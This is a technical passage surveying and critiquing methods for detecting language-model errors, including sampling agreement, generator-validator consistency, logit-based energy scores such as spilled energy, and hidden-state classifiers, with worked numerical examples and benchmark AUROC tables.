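The formula is a lower bound on the entropy of all possible answers because no answer outside the list is more likely than the last one on it. Each missing answer therefore has a $-\log p$ of at least $-\log p_n$, so using $-\log p_n$ instead can only make the total smaller.

Across five models with 2 to 40 billion parameters and three question sets, PRO had an average AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the probability of the single most likely answer, 0.695 for Deg and 0.618 for semantic entropy. These numbers probably understate how well sampling works. Nguyen and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ on about 100 validation examples for each model and question set, but used the recommended settings for the other methods. They also computed semantic entropy on beam search candidates, although it is meant for random samples.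 An answer counted as right if its word overlap with the reference passed a fairly low threshold, so a wrong answer could be marked right because it shared words with the reference.

The method's name is also a little misleading, because repetition still affects the score. In one example from the paper, Gemma-7B answers a question about the sixth president of the United States. "John Quincy Adams" appears three times among the ten candidates, each time with a probability of 0.455, and "John Adams" appears once with 0.159. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, these four candidates remain and PRO is 0.404. Counting each distinct answer once would raise it to 1.36. Much of the apparent confidence therefore comes from the repeats, which are a form of agreement among answers.

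I think any sampling method should have to beat a confidence estimate from a single answer, at least on short factual questions, because that estimate takes almost no extra computation if the token probabilities are available. But it can fail. Ou and colleagues found that sequence probability did far worse than agreement among samples on Llama 3.2, and also on Qwen3 4B when that model reasoned before answering. First-token confidence might do better than sequence probability on direct answers from Llama 3.2, but neither study tested that.

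### Generating an answer and accepting it

A model can also be inconsistent by giving an answer and then rejecting it. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. They measure consistency by having a model generate an answer, then asking it in a separate prompt whether that answer is correct. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time.

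They then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on its own responses, keeping only the cases where generation and checking agreed. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%. The training also improved the quality of the answers and the accuracy of the checks, so the rise can't be due entirely to the model accepting everything it generates, which would also raise consistency.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test that covers all the plausible answers to a question, not just the one the model gives. For the Italy question, it would measure how well the model's probabilities of generating Rome, Milan and Turin correlate with its probabilities of accepting each as correct. A model could rank Rome first both ways but still be more likely to generate Milan than Turin and more likely to accept Turin than Milan. Rodriguez and colleagues found large gaps between the two sets of scores on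 question answering, word meaning and next-word prediction, and narrowed them by training the model to rank the answers in the same order both ways.

Asking a model to check its answer separately could expose an error that all ten samples share. If the model answers Milan ten times but rejects Milan when asked to check it, the rejection is a sign of a possible error that the vote share cannot reveal. P(True) relies on this kind of check alone, while BSDetector (Chen and Mueller, 2023) combines it with agreement among samples.

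In tests by Ou and colleagues, BSDetector did well with some models and badly with others. When Qwen3 4B answered directly, BSDetector reached an AUROC of 0.757 on HumanEval, where Deg was at chance. When the same model reasoned before answering GSM8K questions, BSDetector reached 0.930 and Deg 0.872. But when Llama 3.2 1B answered TriviaQA questions directly, BSDetector scored 0.450 and Deg 0.814. Asking a model to check its answers helps only if the model is good at checking, and a small model's ability to do this needs testing first.

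## Reading energy scores from a model's logits

Even when all the sampled answers to each question agree, the logits behind them can differ between questions, and energy scores are meant to use that difference. The idea began in image recognition, where researchers used logits to detect images unlike those in the training data.

### Energy-based models

An *energy-based model* gives every possible input $x$ a single number, its energy $E(x)$, and converts energies into probabilities:

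$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}$$

Lower energy means higher probability. The constant $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of $\exp(-E(x))$ over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists use the same formula, the Boltzmann distribution, to calculate the probability that a system is in a particular state from that state's energy.

Any function that returns one number can serve as the energy, including a neural network. No computer can calculate $Z$ by adding up a term for every possible image or text, but comparing the probabilities of two inputs doesn't require it. An input with energy −11 is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as one with energy −7, whatever $Z$ is. Adding 100 to every energy leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because $Z$ shrinks by the same factor as each term. A single energy value therefore doesn't show how probable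 an input is, and two values are comparable only if they share the same $Z$.

### The energy function inside a classifier

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that the logits of an ordinary classifier already define an energy. For an image $x$, the classifier computes a logit $f(x)[y]$ for each label $y$, and the softmax turns these into label probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. Grathwohl and colleagues use the same logits to define a joint probability for the image and the label together:

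$$p(x, y) = \frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}, \qquad E(x,y) = -f(x)[y]$$

Adding this up over all labels gives a probability for the image alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y \exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_y \exp(f(x)[y])$$

The logarithm of the summed exponentials is called the *log-sum-exp*. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the usual softmax, so this interpretation applies to any classifier.

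$p(x)$ may be inaccurate, because standard training uses only the label probabilities. Adding 2 to every logit for one image leaves its label probabilities unchanged but makes the image $e^2$, or about 7, times as probable relative to other images. To address this, Grathwohl and colleagues added a training term for $\log p(x)$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their model reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier.

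Even with that extra training, the energy was a worse signal for unfamiliar images than the model's highest label probability. On the task of telling CIFAR-10 images from four other sets, $p(x)$ had AUROC values between 0.65 and 0.75, while the highest label probability scored higher on all four, with values between 0.75 and 0.89.

### Free energy as a sign of unfamiliar input

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, applied the idea to classifiers with no special training. Their score is the free energy

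$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_y \exp(f(x)[y]/T)$$

where $T$ is a temperature. At $T=1$ this equals the energy of Grathwohl and colleagues. An image counts as unfamiliar if its free energy is above a threshold.

The logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the free energy plus the largest logit. On familiar images, the free energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a familiar image had a softmax confidence of 1.00 and an unfamiliar one 0.99, but their free energies were −11.19 and −7.11. An unfamiliar image may match none of the labels well, so all its logits are low, but one label can still lead the others by enough to get 99% of the probability.

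The improvement from using free energy depended on the measure. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a CIFAR-10 classifier wrongly accepted an average of 51.0% of unfamiliar images across six image sets using softmax confidence, and 33.0% using free energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets.

Liu and colleagues argue that standard training lowers the free energy of familiar inputs. This is true once the classifier favours the correct label. Each training step raises the correct label's logit and lowers the others. If the correct label already has most of the probability, the log-sum-exp of the logits also rises, so the free energy falls. If a wrong label has 90% of the probability, the log-sum-exp falls, mainly because that label's logit falls, and the free energy rises.

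Detecting unfamiliar input also differs from detecting errors, because a language model can answer an unusual question correctly and repeat a popular misconception when asked a common one.

### From labels to tokens

In a language model, the labels are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the model makes a new classification at every step. Let $z_t[k]$ be the logit of token $k$ at step $t$, $x_t$ the chosen token and $L_t$ the log-sum-exp of all the logits at that step. The *marginal energy* at the step is $-L_t$. The softmax formula then gives

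$$z_t[x_t] = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + L_t$$

A chosen token's logit is its log-probability plus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. For example, with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the log-sum-exp is 5.066. The first token has a probability of 93.6%, so its log-probability is −0.066, and adding this to the log-sum-exp gives its logit of 5.

This identity means that the softmax removes only the log-sum-exp, $L_t$, so an energy score has an advantage over the full set of probabilities only if $L_t$ is related to errors. The natural control is to compute the same score from log-probabilities and measure how much accuracy it loses.

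Computing an energy score requires raw logits, but some commercial services return log-probabilities instead. The exponentials of a complete set of log-probabilities add up to one, so their log-sum-exp is always zero and the marginal energy computed from them carries no information.

In Minut and colleagues' results, low marginal energy indicates right answers on some datasets and wrong answers on others, although they interpret it as a sign that an answer is likely to be right. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the lowest marginal energy among the answer tokens gave an AUROC of 0.976 on HotpotQA-WC, a set of questions that combine several facts, but 0.144 on IMDB, where the model judges whether film reviews are positive. Someone using marginal energy on a new task would first need labelled answers to find out whether high or low values indicate errors.

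### Semantic Energy: logits grouped by meaning

Ma and colleagues had an earlier energy-based method to build on, LogTokU, which scores a single response from its logits. They point out that two responses with the same meaning can have different energies, so a single response may not represent its group. Semantic Energy combines the logits with the grouping step from semantic entropy. For one question, the calculation is:

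1. Sample $n$ answers, for example five, and group them by meaning.
2. For each answer, take minus the logit of every chosen token and average over the tokens.
3. Add up these averages within a group and divide by $n$, the number of samples in all groups together.

For a group $C$, where answer $i$ has $T_i$ tokens, this gives

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_t[x_t]$$

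Every answer in the group receives this score, and a lower score means less uncertainty. Because step 3 divides by all $n$ samples, the score equals minus the group's vote share times its average logit. Greater agreement and higher logits therefore both lower the score.

Suppose all five answers to one question agree, with an average logit of 15, giving a Semantic Energy score of −15. On a second question, four of five answers agree, with an average logit of 20, and the score for that group is −16. Semantic Energy rates the second question as more certain because its score is lower. Semantic entropy, which is computed from group shares, rates the first as more certain because its entropy is 0, compared with 0.50 for the second.

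That ordering depends on the zero point of the logits. If every logit were 10 higher, the probabilities would be the same, but the scores would be −25 and −24, and the first question would rank as more certain. A higher zero point gives the vote share more weight relative to differences between logits.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B and on ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They used TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They report an average AUROC gain of more than 13 percentage points over semantic entropy, but only for questions where all the sampled answers fell into one group. These are the AUROC values:

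| Model | Question set | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic entropy, one group | Semantic Energy, one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.500 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 |

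When all the sampled answers to a question fall into one group, semantic entropy is zero, so its AUROC on these questions is 0.5. Any signal better than chance would show a gain on them. Over all questions, the gain was between 2.8 and 5.9 points.

An average AUROC of 0.634 on unanimous answers is still useful, because sampling cannot reveal errors in these answers. But the experiment doesn't show that the improvement came from using logits instead of probabilities. Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their only baseline. They did not test the answer's average log-probability, which also varies when all the answers agree. By the identity above, this measure differs from their average logit only by the average log-sum-exp. The gain could therefore come entirely from information that the probabilities already contain.

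The method's theory has a related gap. Ma and colleagues argue that the softmax divides by a sum over the model's vocabulary, whereas the correct denominator would cover everything that could come next in the real world. Nobody can compute that larger sum, so for simplicity they assume it is the same at every step. This is a strong assumption, because the sum would have to be the same for a question about an obscure chemical as for the word after "New" in "New York".

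### Deriving spilled energy

Spilled energy compares two consecutive steps within a single answer. Minut and colleagues start from the chain rule of probability, which gives the probability of a token as a ratio:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{\le t})}{p(x_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the text up to and including token $t$, and the denominator is the probability of the text before it. The softmax is also a ratio, $\exp(z_t[x_t])$ divided by $\exp(L_t)$. Minut and colleagues match numerator to numerator and denominator to denominator, as Grathwohl and colleagues did for images.

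Take the text "The capital of Italy is Rome". At the step that chooses "Rome", this text is in the numerator, so its energy comes from the logit of "Rome". At the following step, when the model chooses what comes after "Rome", the same text is in the denominator, so its energy comes from the log-sum-exp. Minut and colleagues argue that the two readings should agree because they describe the same text. The *spilled energy* is the difference between them:

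$$\Delta E_t = z_t[x_t] - L_{t+1}$$

Suppose the logits at one step are 5, 2 and 1, the model chooses the first token, and the logits at the next step are 4, 3 and 0. The log-sum-exp of the second set is 4.327, so the spilled energy is 5 − 4.327 = 0.673.

A token's log-probability is $z_t[x_t] - L_t$, so spilled energy differs from it only in using the log-sum-exp of the following step. If you add the spilled energies over a text of $N$ tokens, most of the log-sum-exp terms cancel:

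$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Delta E_t = \log P(\text{text}) + L_1 - L_{N+1}$$

The average spill over a long text is therefore close to the average log-probability of its tokens, as long as the log-sum-exp stays within a limited range. Any information that spill adds beyond log-probability has to come from its values at individual tokens.

### Which sign means an error?

The paper is inconsistent about the sign of spilled energy. Its definition in terms of energies equals the log-sum-exp minus the logit, but the expansion printed beside it is the logit minus the log-sum-exp. The formula above uses the expansion's sign, as do the appendix and the slides by Minut and colleagues.

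This choice is harder to reconcile with Minut and colleagues' report that wrong answers have higher spilled energy. Under the convention above, an improbable token directly lowers the spill. In the invented example from the start of the report, Rome had a logit of 9 and Sydney 2. If the next log-sum-exp is 8 in both cases, the spill is 1 for Rome and −6 for Sydney. Sydney would have the higher value only if the log-sum-exp after it were more than 7 lower than after Rome. With the opposite sign, the values are −1 and 6, so the wrong answer has the higher value even when the log-sum-exps are equal. Some of the published plots may therefore use the opposite sign.

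The sign also affects how to combine token scores over a longer answer. Minut and colleagues got their best results by taking the minimum spill over the answer. If the sign is reversed, taking the minimum selects the token with the maximum spill instead. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average AUROC over nine benchmarks was 0.732 with the minimum and 0.501 with the maximum, so a sign error could reduce performance to about chance.

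Their results also suggest that the evaluation treated low values as errors for one of the minimum and maximum, and high values as errors for the other. On IMDB, the two AUROC values add up to exactly 1 for every signal and model with both results. This would happen if the evaluation made that switch and each answer was a single token, so that the minimum and maximum were the same number. Anyone implementing the score should check its sign, and whether low or high values indicate errors, on a small set of labelled answers.

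The choice between minimum and maximum also affects the baseline. For the Llama-3 8B base model, the main results compare the minimum spilled energy, which has an average AUROC of 0.687, with the maximum raw logit, which has 0.569. The appendix reports 0.726 for the minimum raw logit, so the raw logit outperforms spilled energy on this model when both use the minimum.

### The arithmetic test

Minut and colleagues first tested spilled energy on addition problems, where they could control the size of the error. The figure captions describe 13-digit numbers, though the main text describes problems with more than 14 digits. For each problem, they compared the correct sum with a wrong one, which they made by adding a random offset of one of three sizes:

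- 1,000 to 10,000, which they call easy to detect
- 100 to 1,000, which they call medium
- 1 to 10, which they call hard because it usually changes only the last digit or two

The models were Llama-3 8B (base and instruction-tuned), Qwen3 8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Minut and colleagues report that spilled energy separated correct sums from incorrect ones at all three sizes and in every model. It did better than the raw logit, especially for the smallest errors. They present the results as histograms and curves without AUROC values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

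The researchers, not the models, produced the wrong sums in this test. A model that can add would give the altered digit a low probability, so the test mainly measures whether the score detects text that the model would not have written. The model's own errors are harder to detect, because the model generated those digits itself. The test also doesn't compare the score with token log-probability, which should be a strong signal for inserted errors.

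### Scoring only the answer tokens

Spilled energy works poorly when it is computed over a whole response. Minut and colleagues compared scores over full responses with scores over only the exact answer tokens, such as "Rome" in "The capital of Italy is Rome". The figures below are average AUROC values over four models and nine benchmarks. The paper reports the exact-token values and their increases over the full-response values, so the full-response values here were calculated by subtraction.

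| Score | Token value used | Full response | Exact answer tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spilled energy | Minimum | 0.493 | 0.733 | 0.241 |
| Marginal energy | Minimum | 0.472 | 0.672 | 0.200 |
| Marginal energy | Maximum | 0.597 | 0.633 | 0.036 |
| Raw logit | Maximum | 0.469 | 0.561 | 0.092 |

Without the exact tokens, spilled energy is no better than chance. The 24-point gain from using them makes it a useful signal.

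False positives on uninformative tokens help explain this. Minut and colleagues saw them most often on commas, full stops and words at the start of sentences. They suggest that the model spreads its probability over many next tokens at these points, which inflates the spill. After a full stop, for instance, hundreds of words could begin the next sentence. This explanation again fits the opposite sign better, because if the top logit stays the same while more tokens become plausible, the log-sum-exp rises and the logit minus the log-sum-exp falls.

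Finding the answer tokens takes extra work. When a task has a fixed list of labels, a program can search for the label in the response. For open-ended questions, Minut and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the short answer, then checked that the copied text appeared in the original response. They tried up to five times and dropped the response if every attempt failed. On six question sets, extraction succeeded for between 87% and 94% of the responses from Mistral-Instruct. A deployed system could not drop the responses where extraction failed, and responses without a clear answer may well be wrong more often than others. Extracting answers with a second model also adds computation to a method whose main advantage is that it needs only one answer.

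Some mistakes remain hard to detect even in short responses. Minut and colleagues list failures such as naming Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the Moon and giving 10 as the square root of 64. They observed that the score seemed more reliable on factual knowledge than on reasoning and numbers, despite the results on long sums, and called for more investigation.

### Why the spill need not be zero

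A correct language model need not have a spilled energy of zero, so a nonzero value does not by itself reveal an inconsistency. In the worked example, adding 2 to every logit at the second step changes 4, 3 and 0 to 6, 5 and 2. The probabilities are still 72.1%, 26.5% and 1.3%, and the model writes the same text as before. But the log-sum-exp is now 6.327, and the spill changes from 0.673 to −1.327. Subtracting 0.673 from the original first-step logits, or adding it to the original second-step logits, would make the spill zero.

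The derivation goes wrong when it matches numerators and denominators separately. Equal fractions can have different numerators and denominators, as 6/3 and 4/2 do. Likewise, the softmax ratio can equal the ratio of text probabilities even if its numerator and denominator are both off by a common factor, and that factor can vary from step to step.

Replacing each logit with the log-probability of the whole text up to and including that token removes the spill from any language model without changing its probabilities. The log-sum-exp at the next step then equals the log-probability of the same text, so the spill is always zero, but the model still makes all the original's mistakes. Replacing each logit with the token's ordinary log-probability instead makes every log-sum-exp zero, so the spill equals the log-probability of the chosen token. Both altered models would give the same answers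 as the original, but spilled energy would rank those answers differently.

Zero spill would also be an unrealistic target for a real network, because the log-sum-exp would have to fall by 700 over a text of 1,000 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.7. Logits in ordinary language models stay within a much narrower range.

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, depends only on the probability of the correct next token, so it is the same for all these versions. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture or the loss forces the two readings to be equal, but maintain that the language modelling objective implies that they are. The altered models are counterexamples, since they meet that objective equally well but have different spills.

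Temperature also affects the score. At a temperature of 2, the logits in the worked example become 2.5 for the chosen token and 2, 1.5 and 0 at the next step, and the spill falls from 0.673 to −0.055. Scores for different answers are comparable only if they are computed at the same temperature.

### Why energy might still work

Energy scores could still be useful, because a trained network may set the constant in a way that correlates with errors, even though the probabilities do not determine it. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies. They attribute the resemblance to indirect constraints from the network's initial weights and from regularisation, the techniques that keep weights small during training. They describe cross-entropy as ignoring the scale of the logits, but it ignores only a constant added to all of them. Doubling all the logits would change the probabilities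 and the loss.

The mathematics of training suggests how such constraints could work. Cross-entropy raises the correct token's logit and lowers the others by the same total amount, so it doesn't directly change the average logit. In plain gradient descent, the average of the output layer's weight vectors stays at its random initial value, usually close to zero, so the average logit also stays near zero. The log-sum-exp then measures how far the likely tokens' logits are above the vocabulary average, which could plausibly be related to how well the model knows a subject. The average can drift under the more complicated training methods that developers use, so the score may mean different things in different models.

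If the average logit were exactly zero, you could recover each logit from the full list of probabilities by taking the token's log-probability and subtracting the average log-probability over the vocabulary. Energy would still provide information beyond the chosen token's probability, but none that the softmax had discarded.

### Training that changes the log-sum-exp

Some developers add a penalty, often called z-loss, that pulls the log-sum-exp towards zero to keep training stable. If the penalty made it exactly zero, logits would equal log-probabilities. Marginal energy would then be zero everywhere, and spilled energy would equal the log-probability of the chosen token.

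Semantic Energy would have a worse problem. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the negative of the average logit would be zero or higher, and multiplying it by a larger vote share would increase the uncertainty score. With an average log-probability of −0.1, a group with all five votes would score 0.10 and a group with two would score 0.04, so the unanimous answer would look less certain. A weaker penalty would have a smaller effect, but energy scores from models trained with and without the penalty shouldn't be treated as the same measurement.

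Training can also make the log-sum-exp better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their image classifier by penalizing high free energy on familiar images and low free energy on unfamiliar ones. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifier wrongly accepted 3.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 8.5% after a similar fine-tuning method based on the softmax. A language model could be trained similarly on right and wrong answers, but this would require labels, which energy scores otherwise don't need.

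A researcher could test the claim about zero spill separately by training one model with an added penalty on the squared spill and another without it, then comparing how well spilled energy and token log-probability find errors in each. If a spill marks an inconsistency, spilled energy's advantage over log-probability should be larger in the model trained with the penalty.

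## Training a classifier to predict errors

Using an energy score on a new task may require a few labelled answers to check whether high or low scores indicate errors. With several hundred, one can also train an error classifier, which learns the patterns in a model's hidden states that accompany its mistakes.

### The procedure

Hadas Orgad and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of the method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They worked with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on ten datasets. The steps were roughly these:

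1. **Collect the model's own answers.** They used up to 10,000 training questions per dataset, and the models answered freely with greedy decoding. Two models make different mistakes, so each needs its own training set.
2. **Label the answers.** An answer usually counted as right if the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. Refusals were easy to recognise, so the researchers left them out.
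3. **Choose a token and a layer**, and store the hidden state found there.
4. **Fit a classifier** that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. **Choose the settings on held-out data.** The classifier saw 80% of the training questions, and the remaining 20% decided which layer to use.
6. **Measure AUROC** on test questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Steps 5 and 6 need different questions. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so trying five token positions in each layer gives 160 classifiers, and the best score among them on a small set is partly due to luck. Related questions also have to stay on the same side of the split. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept all the answers to each question on one side, because otherwise a classifier could score well by recognising the question.

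The choice of layer strongly affects AUROC. In GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), AUROC rose from 0.60 at the start of the network to 0.81 at the end. In the larger models that Cho and colleagues tested, it peaked at intermediate layers, such as layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 32 of 48 in Qwen2.5 14B.

### Logistic regression on a hidden state

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

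$$P(\text{error}\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

For example, suppose a hypothetical hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the classifier has weights of (0.8, 0.4, −0.6) and a constant of −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9. Adding the constant gives 0.4, which corresponds to an estimated 60% chance of error. Raising the first number from 2 to 3 would increase the total to 1.2 and the estimate to 77%.

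The weight vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along this direction raises the estimated chance of error, and moving it at right angles to $w$ changes nothing. Training looks for the direction that minimises

$$-\sum_i \big[e_i\log p_i+(1-e_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $p_i$ is the classifier's estimate. The last term penalises large weights. A hidden state in Qwen2-7B has 3,584 numbers, and with fewer labelled answers than that, some weight vector can almost always split the training answers perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels at random. The penalty limits this kind of memorising, and the held-out questions reveal it.

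There is also a simple geometric reading of $w$. If the hidden states of right and wrong answers form two clouds with the same bell-shaped spread $\Sigma$ and different centres, the ideal weight vector is

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{wrong}}-\mu_{\text{right}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the average hidden state of one group. Cho and colleagues found that real hidden states come close to this picture. They first reduced the hidden states to the eight directions most related to the labels, and then scored each answer only by its distance from the two averages. In nine models, the AUROC was within about 0.02 of logistic regression on the same eight directions.

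A direction can predict errors without influencing them, so Cho and colleagues also shifted the hidden states of Qwen2-7B-Instruct along the direction while the model answered 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The model got 61% of the questions wrong when the shift was away from the "correct" side and still got 52% wrong when it was towards that side. A random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point, so the direction that predicts errors does affect the model's answers.

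### From P(IK) to the exact answer tokens

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. P(IK) is estimated from the question alone, whereas P(True) is based on the model's judgment of a proposed answer. To create the training labels, they sampled many answers to each question and marked them. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are right, the target for that question is two thirds.

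P(IK) is available before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to decide whether to look something up first. But P(IK) is a score for the question, so it cannot distinguish between different answers. If a model answers Rome in six samples and Milan in three, P(IK) is the same for all nine.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small network to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states as it processed them. Unlike P(IK), their classifier judges a particular piece of text. However, the statements were supplied to the model, which may represent a false sentence it reads differently from an error it makes itself.

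Orgad and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' own answers and searched every layer and token for the ones that best predicted errors. The signal was strong immediately after the question, as one would expect if P(IK) measures something real. It weakened as the model generated its response, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again, less strongly, near the end. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the peak is at "Hartford".

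One likely reason is that a hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Before "Hartford", the model hasn't written its answer yet. Several words later, much of the hidden state concerns what to say next about the city. When the answer spanned several tokens, the last one worked better than the first, and about as well as the token just after the answer.

Most earlier classifiers read the last token of the question or of the whole response. The AUROC values below are for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with training and test questions from the same dataset. The lowest-probability column shows results for a method that uses the probability of the least likely exact answer token and needs no training.

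| Dataset | Task | Lowest probability | Classifier at end of question | Classifier at end of response | Classifier at last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Movies | Who played a role | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA | Combining facts | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA-WC | The same, with documents | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
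| NQ-WC | Search queries, with documents | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Math | Word problems | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Winobias | The same, with gender stereotypes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| NLI | Whether one text entails another | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

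Reading the exact answer instead of the end of the response raised AUROC by 0.04 to 0.18 across all ten datasets, a large gain given that the classifier itself did not change. This approach, like spilled energy, requires finding the answer in the text. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each of the four models extracted the answer from its own output at least 95% of the time.

The classifier's lead over token probability was less consistent. On TriviaQA, it did no better than the lowest token probability for two base models, scoring 0.84 against 0.85 with Mistral 7B and matching it at 0.82 with Llama 3 8B. The classifier helped more with the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, which may be because instruction tuning can distort a model's probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues saw.

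Cho and colleagues found a similar dependence on the dataset when they compared their distance score with P(True) on Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On TruthfulQA, the distance score reached 0.93 and P(True) reached 0.48. On science, fact-checking and common-sense questions, the two were within about 0.03 of each other, with P(True) slightly ahead on the common-sense questions. The answers being judged came from the datasets, not the model, so these figures are a weaker guide to performance in a deployed system than those of Orgad and colleagues.

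### Training without error labels

Labelling answers as correct or incorrect requires reference answers, which may not exist for the questions a system will receive. *Semantic Entropy Probes* instead trains a classifier to predict, from one hidden state, whether the semantic entropy of several sampled answers is high or low. A program can compute this target for each training question without reference answers. Once trained, the classifier can estimate the disagreement among answers to a new question without sampling them.

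Yin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *KA2L*, use this idea to find questions that a model should study in further training. They store the hidden state of the last token from a run at a temperature of 0.1, sample more answers at a higher temperature, and label a question "unknown" if its semantic entropy $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. A small neural network learns these labels. To set the threshold, they minimise the average squared gap between the entropy and its label:

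$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i-\mathbb{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\big)^2$$

The formula nearly fixes the threshold in advance, although Yin and colleagues call it dynamic. A question adds $s^2$ to the total if it is labeled "known" and $(1-s)^2$ if it is labeled "unknown", and the second is smaller whenever $s$ is above 0.5. The best threshold therefore divides the questions at 0.5 nats, as long as the candidate thresholds are spaced finely enough. With ten samples, a nine-to-one split ($s = 0.33$) counts as known, while an eight-to-two split ($s = 0.5004$) barely counts as unknown. With five samples, a question counts as unknown if even one answer differs from the rest.

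The larger problem is that the classifier inherits semantic entropy's failure to detect self-consistent errors. It is trained to treat the hidden state behind a consistently repeated wrong answer as a sign that the model knows the answer.

Cho and colleagues report that classifiers trained on semantic entropy did not separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas classifiers trained on correctness labels did. They give no AUROC for the entropy-trained classifiers, but they measured semantic entropy itself on TruthfulQA, using five samples per question. It averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.58, so even a classifier that imitated it perfectly would detect errors poorly.

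TruthfulQA is close to the worst case for an entropy target, because its questions tend to elicit confident wrong answers. Pairing right and wrong answers to each question may have made the test harder still. Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so if both answers were assigned the same entropy as their target, training gave the classifier no basis for scoring them differently. The result is a good reason to prefer correctness labels where misconceptions are likely, but it doesn't show that entropy targets fail on ordinary factual questions, where semantic entropy is a much better signal.

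### Reading the path across layers

A hidden state is the sum of the updates from earlier layers, and very different sequences of updates can produce the same state. Eusebi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the path of updates across layers. In each layer $\ell$, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a vector $m_\ell$ to the hidden state. They recorded these vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the model picks an answer, and computed the running sum $s_\ell = m_1+\dots+m_\ell$, which is the path's position after $\ell$ layers.

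They describe each layer with eleven measurements, two of which are numerically identical. *Curvature* is one minus the cosine of the angle between successive updates, so it is 0 for a straight continuation, 1 for a right-angled turn and 2 for a reversal. *Cumulative coherence* divides the distance from the starting point by the length of the path:

$$\frac{\lVert s_\ell\rVert}{\sum_{k\le \ell}\lVert m_k\rVert}$$

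Suppose the first update is (3, 0). If the second is (4, 0), the path is straight and its coherence is 1. If the second is (0, 4), the path is 7 units long but ends 5 units from the start, so its coherence is 5/7, or about 0.71. Other measurements record the relative size of each update and whether it points towards the final position. None of these measurements changes if all the updates double in size.

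The classifier is again a logistic regression. It receives each measurement twice, once as it is and once multiplied by the softmax probability of the chosen answer, so a sharp turn can count for more when the model is confident. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, and the remaining weights show which layers and measurements the classifier relies on.

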